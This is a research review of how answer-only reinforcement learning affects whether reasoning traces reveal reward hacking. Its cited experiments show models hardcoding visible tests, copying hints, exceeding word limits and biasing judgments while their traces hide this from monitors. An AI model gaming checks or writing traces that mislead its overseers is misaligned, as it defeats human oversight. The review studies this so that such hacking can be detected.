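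GRPO can give different tokens different advantages if a grader scores each step. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version for process supervision in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. If three steps in a row have normalised rewards of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens have advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The second step's negative reward lowers the advantage of the first step but doesn't affect the third.

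### What the answer term strengthens

The answer term makes the rewarded answer more likely given both the prompt and the trace. It can do this by strengthening the answer tokens' attention to the prompt, to the trace, or to both.

A toy model shows how both can grow at once. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model chooses between them using a weight u on the hint in the prompt and a weight v on the conclusion of the trace. The hint is right 75% of the time and the trace 90% of the time. Both weights start at zero, so the model guesses at random. A small increase in each weight raises the expected reward at the following rate, where the ¼ is the slope of the logistic function that turns the weights into a probability:

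Rate for u (hint) = ¼ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125

Rate for v (trace) = ¼ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.2

Training strengthens the reasoning trace's influence faster than the hint's, because the trace is more reliable. The hint's influence also grows, because the hint usually points to the rewarded answer. Only cases where the two point to different answers can train the model to rely on one over the other.

Jia and colleagues designed one of their training methods to stop the update from directly reinforcing the answer's attention to the prompt. Even with that attention blocked, the answer term can change what the network computes at the positions of the trace, because the answer tokens use the results of that computation. The answer term could therefore strengthen internalised reasoning as well as reasoning in words.

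### Same answers, same reward

Answer-only grading is indifferent between the two routes. To see why, write the expected reward for a prompt as a sum over possible answers:

Expected reward = sum over answers of p(answer | P) × R(P, answer)

p(answer | P) = sum over traces of π(trace | P) × π(answer | P, trace)

The trace affects the expected reward only by changing the overall probability of each answer. Suppose one model calculates 84 ÷ 7 × 3 in its trace, and another does the calculation within its layers and writes an unrelated trace. If they give each answer with the same probability, they earn the same expected reward.

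A coding experiment by Yan and Hewitt comes close to showing this in practice. They deliberately used a flawed reward, which rewarded programs that passed some of the tests but not all. After training with three different random seeds, gpt-oss-20b received this reward on 67% of problems, give or take 3 points. Its traces varied far more between runs. In some runs they contained a draft of the program, and in others they had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code". A monitor's g-mean² score for detecting the behaviour averaged 0.27, with a spread of 0.27. Three runs are few, but they suggest the reward did little to determine what the model wrote before its answer.

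The indifference argument has limits, because two models that earn the same reward can still receive different updates and may give different answers to questions that weren't in training. The argument also stops applying once any part of the training objective depends on the trace. Examples include DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language and the penalty for diverging from a reference model. Training described as answer-only therefore often depends on more than the answer.

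### What breaks the tie

If the reward does not favour either route, other features of training decide which one the model learns.

The result depends partly on the model that training starts from, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces. If a model takes a certain approach in 1% of its outputs, a group of 16 outputs has about a 15% chance of containing at least one example. If the starting model nearly always works through a problem before answering, training will mostly have worked answers to reinforce, and the pull towards the reference model helps keep the traces similar to that model's.

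How easily a model can learn to answer directly also matters. Copying a number from the prompt is easy, but other direct solutions can be hard to find. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to solve a puzzle without a reasoning trace, although a network of fixed depth can, in principle, solve it completely. On inputs of 128 elements, the networks reached only 25% accuracy because training did not find the full solution. A model may therefore keep reasoning in text on a task it could have learned to do directly.

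Output length is a third influence. Answer-only grading doesn't penalize long outputs, but most training runs cap their length (Yan and Hewitt used 8,192 tokens), and a model that reaches the cap before answering can't earn the reward. The original GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, so it reinforces each token of a short correct output more than each token of a long one, but discourages each token of a long wrong output less than each token of a short one. An explicit length penalty directly lowers the reward for longer traces.

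### Problems that need written steps

Some problems need more steps in sequence than the network's layers can provide. A model can't answer these directly, so answer-only grading has to favour models that use their traces. Theorists have studied which problems these are by comparing Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output.

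A Transformer has the same depth in a single pass however long the prompt is. This limits the Transformer to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results place Transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

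Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit changes with the number of tokens the model can write before it answers. For a prompt of length n, their results are:

| Tokens before the answer | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
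| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads an input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. Following the order of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them is a task of this kind. A language model that writes down the order after each move needs only a simple lookup for the next step, but one that has to answer immediately must combine all the moves within its layers.

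In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied Transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without a trace, these Transformers are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T written steps, a Transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, but a number of steps proportional to log n does not take it beyond AC⁰. Li and colleagues also trained small models on four tasks. One, modular addition, suits parallel computation. The other three, including the cup-like task of combining permutations, seem to need sequential steps. On these three, models without a trace needed many layers or failed, while models with a trace succeeded once they had a few layers.

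The theorems don't establish what trained models do. The claim that combining permutations is too hard for TC⁰ depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, and He and colleagues list that conjecture as open. The limits also apply as prompts grow without bound, so a real model with many layers may still handle every prompt length used in practice. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, sometimes for slightly unusual versions of the architecture, but not that training finds them. A proof that a Transformer can solve a problem with a trace also doesn't show whether a particular model uses its trace on a problem it could solve directly.

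He and colleagues narrowed part of this gap with a theorem that covers any Transformer, however developers trained it. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling:

Accuracy with the trace replaced ≤ ceiling of the task

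One puzzle asks for the combined effect of a series of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. If the conjecture holds, a network can do essentially no better than chance, or 1.7%, without using a trace. He and colleagues trained small Transformers to solve the puzzle with a trace, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The networks scored between 70.9% and 80.4% with their own traces and between 1.4% and 1.9% when the researchers replaced the traces. This is good evidence that models trained with answer-only grading can still answer through their stated reasoning when a task requires it.

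The length at which a task starts to require a trace depends on the network. Without a trace, networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters are larger than these networks, but they scored at most 3% on a verbal version with filler in place of the trace, even with only four rearrangements. They did equally badly on two easier versions whose ceiling is 100%, so their failure shows that they hadn't learned a direct method and doesn't test the theorem.

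The ceiling on ordinary mathematics is unknown. He and colleagues replaced the traces of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, and the largest model retained the most accuracy. The models needed their traces for most of the problems they could solve. They could solve the rest without a trace, and the experiment doesn't show whether they relied on the trace when they had one.

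The theorem also doesn't require a readable trace. A model could record each arrangement of the cups in a private code and still depend on every word. But the theorem does limit internalised reasoning, because writing more words adds no depth if they carry no information about the problem.

A hint can also remove the need for written steps, because a model can copy it in a single lookup however long the calculation is. A model has to reason to solve a problem that needs serial computation, but a shortcut lets it earn the reward without solving the problem.

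### A worked example: copying a hint

Suppose a hint is right 75% of the time, and a model that actually does the calculation is right 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Under answer-only grading, calculation earns 0.90 on average and copying earns 0.75, so training favours calculation. Early in training, however, the model might calculate correctly only 60% of the time, and copying would then earn more. A model could learn to copy before it becomes good at arithmetic, and once it copies most answers, it produces fewer calculations for training to improve. The small model that Jia and colleagues trained on hinted arithmetic did come to rely increasingly on the hint.

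Now add a length penalty. Suppose the reward for a correct answer shrinks by 0.4 times a length score, which is 0.8 for an output with full working and 0.2 for a bare copy:

Calculating: 0.90 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.612

Copying: 0.75 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.69

Copying now earns a higher reward than calculation, although it is less accurate. With these numbers, this happens once the penalty is above about 0.26. The penalty has unintentionally made the reward favour the direct route.

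A model can also copy the answer and write plausible working around it. Process supervision treats this differently from a bare copy:

| Behaviour | Answer only | With length penalty | What a step grader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates | 0.90 | 0.612 | Working that leads to the answer |
| Copies without working | 0.75 | 0.69 | No working |
| Copies and adds working | 0.75 | 0.51 | Working that appears to lead to the answer |

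A step grader can give a low score to an answer copied from the hint without any working, because there are no steps to approve. It can't reliably distinguish copying with added working from calculation. When the hint is right, both traces can contain the same words, such as "84 divided by 7 is 12, and 12 times 3 is 36." When the hint is wrong, the added working needs a false step to reach the hinted answer, and a grader that checks arithmetic can catch that step. But a mistake in a real calculation looks the same, so the grader still can't distinguish copying from calculation.

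The two designs therefore have opposite effects on decorative working. In this example, copying with added working earns less reward than any other behaviour under a length penalty, while a step grader gives the model a reason to add the working.

Some steps are also too large for a grader to check. He et al. point out that a model grading a trace in a single pass has the same limited depth as any other single pass. It can check a step that follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps, but if the trace skips a long calculation, the grader would have to redo it. In the extreme case of a bare answer, checking is as hard as solving the problem.

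### Traces that mislead without intent

A trace can mislead its readers even if nothing in training rewards concealment. The two main accounts of how this could happen differ on whether the trace still affects the answer.

**Vestigial reasoning** is text that a model keeps writing even though it no longer affects the answer. The text may once have helped the model, or may only have come before rewarded answers. For example, a model might first learn to solve a type of question step by step and later learn to answer it within its layers. The reward then no longer depends on the steps, so answer-only grading does not remove them. The two methods in effect compete during training, and the trace that remains depends partly on which one the model learned first. If this account is right, removing the trace from the trained model would leave most answers unchanged.

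Luck can reinforce useless phrases, but on average it should discourage them just as often, as described above, so it doesn't explain why they would spread steadily through training. Useless text is easier to explain if it was useful earlier, was common in the starting model, or changed as a side effect of learning the answer.

Even a small length penalty might remove text that does nothing, but the model could then stop writing any trace on easy tasks, and readers would lose whatever they could still learn from an outdated trace about how the model used to reason. The penalty might also lead the model to pack more meaning into fewer words. Vestigial text sometimes shrinks without a penalty too, as in the traces that were reduced to "Output code".

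Vestigial text is also hard to identify by reading. A phrase that looks pointless may be a marker that the model writes when it detects the hint and uses later when it answers. Removing the phrase would then change the answer, and the trace would be part of the mediated route even though a reader couldn't interpret it.

In **nudged reasoning**, the trace still determines the answer, but an influence it doesn't mention shapes the trace. At many points in a trace, a model could reasonably continue in several ways, such as recalling one fact or another, or deciding whether to recheck a step. A hint can make the options that favour its answer slightly more likely each time. For example, suppose 21 sentences each lean independently towards one of two answers and the majority decides. If a hint raises each sentence's chance of leaning towards its answer from 50% to 60%, the chance that the majority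 favours that answer rises from 50% to about 83%, though every sentence may still look normal on its own.

Answer-only grading can strengthen this pattern through the trace term. If the hint is usually right, sentences that favour the hinted answer tend to come before rewarded answers, and the update makes those sentences more likely. Mentioning the hint adds no reward of its own, though it may help in a long trace, where repeating a detail makes it easier to use, or when the model is deciding whether to reconsider an answer. In a short trace it often doesn't help, so the model can leave the hint out even if it has no tendency to deceive.

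The best evidence for nudging is still the experiment in which Macar and colleagues pasted parts of hinted traces under the original questions. It shows that the trace alone could carry the hint's influence, but it doesn't rule out that the hint also affected the answer directly when the model first responded. Nudging also fits history questions better than arithmetic, because a trace can favour one historical answer by emphasising some facts over others, whereas a nudge towards 39 in 84 ÷ 7 × 3 has to produce a false statement.

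The model has to choose each nudge within a single pass, so a plan that needs many steps would still have to appear in the text, where a monitor could read it. But small biases can add up over many decisions, and a monitor that reads one plausible trace at a time would have trouble noticing them.

One way to tell the two accounts apart is to give the trace to a model that never had the training. Yan and Hewitt did this with models that they had asked to stay within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. The trained models' answers ran to as much as three times the limit, though their traces mostly discussed keeping to it. When they gave the original, untrained model these traces, it tended to exceed the limit too, because the traces also listed more topics than it could cover within the limit. The list of topics was therefore still shaping the answer, even though the remarks about keeping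 to the limit may have been vestigial.

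## Answer-only grading when a shortcut earns the reward

In the worked example, a model could earn much of the reward by copying a hint instead of doing the calculation. Several groups have trained models on tasks with similar shortcuts, grading only the output. The models learned the shortcuts and seldom mentioned them in their traces. It is less clear how often they also reached their answers without relying on the trace.

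### A guess that is usually right

Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. The training objective had no term to keep the model close to its starting version, so nothing in it depended directly on the content of the reasoning trace.

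Accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score a model would get by always copying the professor's guess. A model that worked out the answers itself but sometimes made mistakes could get the same score, so the informative problems are the ones where the guess was wrong. On those, the model gave the professor's answer increasingly often as training went on.

The share of traces that contained the guessed number stayed low and unstable. This test was looser than most hint tests, because the researchers searched only for the number and did not require the model to acknowledge the hint. A model that reasoned its way to 39, even through a convenient error, would normally write 39 in its trace. Most of the guesses were also right, so a correct calculation would usually contain the guessed number. The low rate therefore suggests that many traces stopped before a final number or reached a different one.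 That is hard to explain as nudged reasoning, in which the trace leads to the hinted answer. The search may have missed some traces that gave the number in another form, such as a fraction instead of a decimal.

When the researchers edited the guessed number in either the prompt or the trace, as described earlier, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt as training continued. But they could edit the number in a trace only if it appeared there, so this result may cover only a minority of traces or partly repeat the finding about mentions of the number.

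The gradient measures work whether or not the number appears in the trace. They showed more dependence on the prompt and less on the trace under standard training than under the modified methods Jia and colleagues tested as remedies. Several measures agree, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model bypassed the trace, although it comes from one small model on one kind of problem.

### Code that passes only the visible tests

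In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues gave models a faulty program and some tests, and asked for a corrected version. The reward depended on passing these visible tests, and the researchers kept other tests hidden. A model can pass the visible tests without fixing the program by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. In the published example problem, the prompt included an instruction not to do this.

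Gemma3-4B soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden tests levelled off at about 0.32. Lookup tables became more common over the same period. Gemma3-12B, which is three times the size, showed the same pattern, with hidden passes well below visible ones.

Both models almost never disclosed the lookup table in their traces. The main measure counted a lookup-table solution as disclosed only if the trace also contained lookup code, so it would miss plans described in plain English. For the 4B model, the researchers therefore had a language model judge whether each trace disclosed the strategy in any form, and the result was similar.

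In the published example, the program was supposed to check whether a small grid of symbols appeared inside a larger one. In its trace, the trained model flagged unhandled inputs as a problem, repeated itself 11 times and recommended a sliding window, a standard way to compare the grids. But its answer was a lookup table for the eight visible tests.

The stated plan and the submitted program use different strategies, which is the stronger sign that the model bypassed its stated reasoning. Someone who read only the trace would expect an honest attempt at a repair. The test inputs also appear nowhere in the trace, so the model must have taken them from the prompt. This is weaker evidence, because a model that openly planned to hardcode the tests could also copy the inputs from the prompt when writing its answer.

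### Rewards that contradict the prompt

Both of these shortcuts rely on something in the prompt, either the professor's guess or the visible tests. Yan and Hewitt studied rewards for behaviour that the prompt gives no reason to expect. They trained two copies of each model on identical prompts, one with a true reward that matched the stated task and the other with a misspecified reward that favoured something else. Because only the reward differed, they could attribute systematic differences between the traces to the reward.

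The experiment covered three tasks:

- **Length:** The prompt set a word limit of between 909 and 1,472 words, depending on the model. The true reward favoured responses within the limit, and the misspecified reward favoured responses over it. The researchers chose limits that about 90% of each model's ordinary responses would meet.
- **Judging:** The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two responses, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's, that people had rated equally good. The true reward was highest for a score of 0.5 each, and the misspecified reward was highest for giving Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1.
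- **Coding:** The prompt asked for a program that passed every test. The true reward required the program to pass all ten, while the misspecified reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

An output counted as a hack if the misspecified reward scored it higher than the true reward did. A monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, then read the stated task, the question and the trace, and judged whether the model was pursuing the task. The results below are averages over three training runs. The last column is the g-mean² score described earlier, with the misspecified reward in place of the hint.

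| Task | Model | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Intervention g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 100% | 0.31 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 100% | 0.23 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 0% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 100% | 0.01 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 100% | 0.04 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 0% | 93% | 0.02 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 67% | 0.27 |
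| | gpt-oss-120b | 11% | 61% | 0.20 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 15% | 59% | 0.00 |

On average, models hacked 87% of the time after training on the misspecified reward and 5% after training on the true one. The average g-mean² was 0.13, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs. On the length and judging tasks, models trained on the true reward never hacked, so all the hacks there can be attributed to the misspecified reward. This removes the uncertainty about causal recall that affects many hint tests.

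In the length task, the models mostly discussed how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. The monitor didn't see these outputs, so the low scores show only how little the traces revealed. A program that counted words would have caught every one of these hacks.

A more capable monitor helped only when the trace contained useful clues. The average score was 0.04 with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini and 0.13 with gpt-5.6-luna. The stronger monitor detected more traces that listed too many topics for the word limit, and it could check draft programs for errors. It did hardly any better on the judging task, because the models rarely discussed which company's model had written each response.

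To test whether the explicit contradiction between prompt and reward had caused the low scores, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length experiment without stating the limit in the prompt. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, but the score for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.31 to 0.15, while the score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.23 to 0.37 because it listed more topics in its traces. Monitorability can therefore be poor without such a contradiction, at least on this task.

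### Low disclosure without bypass

In both studies, the grader rewarded something that the prompt did not ask for. The grader for the arithmetic problems was accurate, but it rewarded copied answers as much as calculated ones. The professor's guess is in the prompt, so a model can copy it straight into the answer. But a preference for long responses comes from training and is stored in the model's weights, so it can affect any token the model writes.

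Low disclosure of a hack does not show whether the model answered through its stated reasoning or around it. If a preference for the shortcut acts while the model writes the trace, the answer can still follow from the trace. If the preference acts only once the model starts its answer, the trace does not indicate what that answer will be. A monitor could miss the hack in either case.

Yan and Hewitt provide some evidence about which of these happened. When they gave the hacking models' traces to the original, untrained models, as described earlier, those models hacked at the following rates:

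| Task | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 92% | 93% | 85% |
| Judging | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| Coding | 36% | 27% | 26% |

The judging results show most clearly that low disclosure does not imply bypass. The monitor caught almost none of these hacks, but the traces often ended with the biased scores, and the original model copied them. In those cases the preference for Gemini had already shaped the trace, and the trace was enough to produce the biased answer. A monitor could see that the model favoured one response, but the trace gave little sign that the company label was the reason.

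The coding task is the only one of the three where the results lean towards the trained models bypassing their stated reasoning. The original models hacked about half as often as the trained ones. Some traces had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code", and the original models sometimes replaced the reasoning in the other traces with their own. Some of the original models' hacks may also have been ordinary mistakes that failed the tests, so the traces may have contributed even less than these rates suggest.

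The test shows whether a trace is enough to produce a hack, but not whether the trained model needed the trace to hack. The reverse test would give the hacking model a trace from its counterpart trained on the true reward. If it still wrote 2,700 words after a trace that planned a short response, the preference for length would be affecting the answer directly rather than through the trace.

### Cutting the trace short

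In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models still need their traces to earn the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on hard mathematics problems with one of two loopholes, and compared them with models trained without any. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In the other, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

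TRACE cuts each reasoning trace at several points and forces the model to answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, but it measures the average reward at each point rather than whether the answer stays the same. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept. A high score means the model could earn the reward after only a little reasoning.

When the answer was disguised, the hacking model could earn the reward from a small part of its trace, while its counterpart needed nearly all of its own. The hacking model also failed when the ID number was missing or wrong. On a problem about counting the irregular triangles formed by a cube's corners, it could give the hinted answer early in its trace, but it went on to write a wrong intermediate result and then appeared to correct itself. This is strong evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because the model could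 give the answer before the apparent correction.

The loophole for negative numbers is harder to interpret. In one case, the model calculated 57,600 × 2 = 115,200 in its trace and then answered −115,200. The grader accepted any negative number, so an early guess of −7 would score as well as −115,200. Models trained this way also gave negative numbers when forced to answer early, and therefore earned the reward almost immediately. The high TRACE score shows that the reward didn't depend on the trace, but the digits of the final answer probably did, and only the minus sign seems to have bypassed the reasoning.

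For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the disguised answer, TRACE identified hacking responses with an F1 score near 1.0. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The score for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning traces levelled off near 0.7. On a coding task with a solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

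Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* by measuring confidence instead of reward. They also disguised answers as question numbers, and in a separate setting, their grader accepted any multiple of five. After each step of the trace, they forced the model to begin its answer and measured how concentrated its probabilities were. Confidence tended to be high early when the answer depended on a shortcut, and rose more gradually when it didn't.

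For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, this measure reached an F1 score of about 0.90 with either loophole. GPT-4o, reading only the traces, scored 0.62 for the disguised answers and 0.60 for the multiples of five. Many traces therefore looked sound even though the model had settled on an answer early.

Early confidence is only indirect evidence that a model used a shortcut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also get a high TRACE score by solving an easy problem quickly and continuing to write. They suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained model with its starting version on questions without loopholes, but they did not test this. Both studies used small models and planted loopholes simpler than most real ones.

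Misspecified rewards are not the only cause of early commitment. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied three existing models that they had not trained to use hints. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activations from before the first word of the trace. The classifiers predicted whether a hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. A high rate of early commitment after training is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless researchers also measure the model before training or train a comparison model.

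The classifiers may also have detected uncertainty rather than a decision, since a model that is unsure about a question is probably easier to sway. In a related test on traces that never mentioned the hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin recovered the hinted option from activations at the end of the trace with over 86% accuracy in two of the three models. Accuracy was high even when the model had rejected the hint, so the activations still represented the hinted option when the model did not choose it.

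### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning works towards a preferred conclusion by stressing the points in its favour and playing down those against it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because a trace could accurately reflect how a model reached its answer even if the process was biased from the start.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the other four each rewarded a consistent preference for one type of option (safe, risky, immediate or delayed). For each prompt, the model wrote 16 outputs, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. They then tested the model with prompts listing principles that required the opposite of the rewarded behaviour.

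As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and reinterpreted them more often to justify their choices. In one trace, a model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the traces for motivated reasoning on a five-point scale, and the ratings rose with training in all five settings. Its rating was within one point of a human's on 46 of 50 sampled traces.

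The traces also misled a weak monitor. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B correctly flagged some violations when it read only the principles and the answer, but approved them when it also read the trace. The number of these cases grew during training. The larger Gemini model made this mistake on at most two of about 60 examples, so the problem depends heavily on the monitor.

This experiment does not establish whether a biased argument in the trace produced the answer or the model selected the answer first and wrote the argument to fit. Outside the harmful-request setting, the main prompts also encouraged justification after the fact by asking the model what it thought was right before it considered the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily. They ran each experiment only once, on a single model.

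The traces differ from those in the word-limit experiment, where models planned to comply and then didn't. The timing of the conflict may explain the difference. Yan and Hewitt included the word limit in every training prompt, so a model could learn to discuss the limit and exceed it anyway. Howe and Carroll's models saw the conflicting principles only after training, in prompts that required the models to address them. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

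Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, also looked at shortcuts that depend on both the prompt and a learned preference. In one setting, they rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when summaries of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI. For sceptical users, they rewarded reasonable answers. The trained model rarely explained in its trace why it agreed with some users and corrected others.

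Their two other settings were questions with hints towards wrong answers and a word puzzle in which honest self-criticism could lower the score. Across the three settings, models that frequently hacked were inconsistent about disclosing it, and most disclosures were brief. On the hinted questions, the model already tended to mention hints before training, so its later disclosure rate partly reflects that tendency.

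### Shortcuts that need written steps

Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and most of the shortcuts in this section are similarly easy. Wang and colleagues tested shortcuts that take some work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with an explicit hint, but replaced the hinted number with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The hardest version needed three steps.

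The model took longer to learn the harder shortcuts but eventually earned nearly the full reward with every version. The 72-billion-parameter monitor detected the hacking much better when the hint required more calculation, because the model wrote the calculation in its trace. The monitor still often missed the direct hint and the loophole for negative numbers. These results fit the view of the trace as working memory, although a larger model might calculate something as short as 3 × 3 + 3 without writing it out.

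## Verifiable-reward RL on ordinary tasks

Developers who use verifiable-reward RL usually try to prevent shortcuts like the professor's guess by choosing problems with known answers and a checker that accepts only correct answers. The reward still doesn't depend on what the trace contains, so training could make traces more or less informative, and experiments have found both effects.

### Early gains in monitorability

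In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Harvard researchers tracked two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, through 800 steps of GRPO. Both models could already write long reasoning traces. The researchers trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, with 3,600 to 5,000 problems in each set, and other copies on mixtures of these. The instruction-following problems require text that meets conditions a program can check, such as a word limit. Models earned a reward for correct output, plus a small bonus for keeping their reasoning inside its tags.

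During training, the researchers tested the models on separate questions containing hints towards wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion, leaked grading code or an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into a computer system. A monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each hint had influenced the answer, and the researchers calculated g-mean² from these judgments. The training problems contained no such hints, so any change in the score was a side effect of learning to solve ordinary problems.

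The table gives the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

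The first column compares the best early score with the starting model's, and the second compares later scores with that early best. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. After that, the scores of models trained on a single domain mostly levelled off, and those of models trained on mathematics fell. The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to beat the starting score even if the model hasn't improved.

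The averages also mask some declines in monitorability. Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions after training on science. It became much less monitorable on code and on a test that gave it a reason to hide dangerous knowledge.

### Data mix, difficulty and capability

Instruction-following data helped most as part of a mixture. These are the highest scores that each model reached:

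| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four domains | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All except instruction following, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding the data raised the peak for both models. For the smaller model, though, instruction following alone did worse than the mixture without it. The two-stage version did best, but it also ran for 1,200 steps instead of 800.

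Better instruction following doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Among models trained without this data, those that followed instructions better were not generally more monitorable, and some were less so. The researchers suggest that having to satisfy strict constraints makes a model's reasoning and output more consistent with each other. A simpler possibility is that models learn to restate the prompt's conditions in their traces, so they also tend to restate hints. Neither explanation has been tested.

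Most models improved at their tasks during training, but better performance also didn't reliably predict higher monitorability. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, better performance went with higher monitorability on mathematics and often with lower monitorability elsewhere. In Qwen3-4B, the relationship was negative on mathematics and positive on code.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. The researchers trained the smaller model for 400 steps on easy, medium and hard sets of mathematics problems. Easy problems were those a model had solved in 8 to 16 of 16 attempts, hard problems were those it had solved in 1 to 8, and the medium set mixed the two.

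| Training problems | Average score | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Science tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

More than half of the gap between easy and hard training comes from the mathematics tests. Without them, the averages are 0.37 and 0.25. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of reward to learn from, because a model rarely solves hard problems. In GRPO, when all the outputs in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the update has nothing to reinforce. The model trained on hard problems also performed much worse, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

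Monitorability was also lower on harder questions. It fell as logic puzzles got larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. A hint lets a model skip the written reasoning that a long problem might otherwise require. The researchers suspect that when a question is too hard for a model, it relies on the hint without clearly saying so.

### Why the score might rise

One internal change that accompanied the gains was lower entropy, meaning that the models were less uncertain about each next token. Checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with lower entropy usually had higher g-mean² scores; the correlation between entropy and score was about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical exam questions. The researchers think that training narrows a model's reasoning to a few consistent patterns, which are easier to monitor.

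Lower entropy could also raise the score without any change in the traces. The researchers averaged g-mean² only over questions where the hinted answer appeared more often with the hint than without it. Suppose a hint has no effect, and the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time by chance. If the model answers four times with the hint and eight times without, the question would still enter the average about 29% of the time. It would usually score zero, because there is no influence for the trace to mention. If training cuts the 10% to 2%, such questions enter only about 8% of the time, and the average rises. The researchers excluded tests on which hints changed fewer than 5% of answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

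Attention also changed. Monitorability correlated positively with attention from the trace to the prompt and from the answer to the prompt, and negatively with attention from the answer to the trace.

This is a reason to doubt that the models were using their traces more. In a hint test, the hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt while reasoning is more likely to disclose the hint. If it also attends more to the prompt while answering, it may copy the hint directly. A trace could discuss the professor's guess at length without affecting the answer, and the monitor would still be right to flag the guess. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason.

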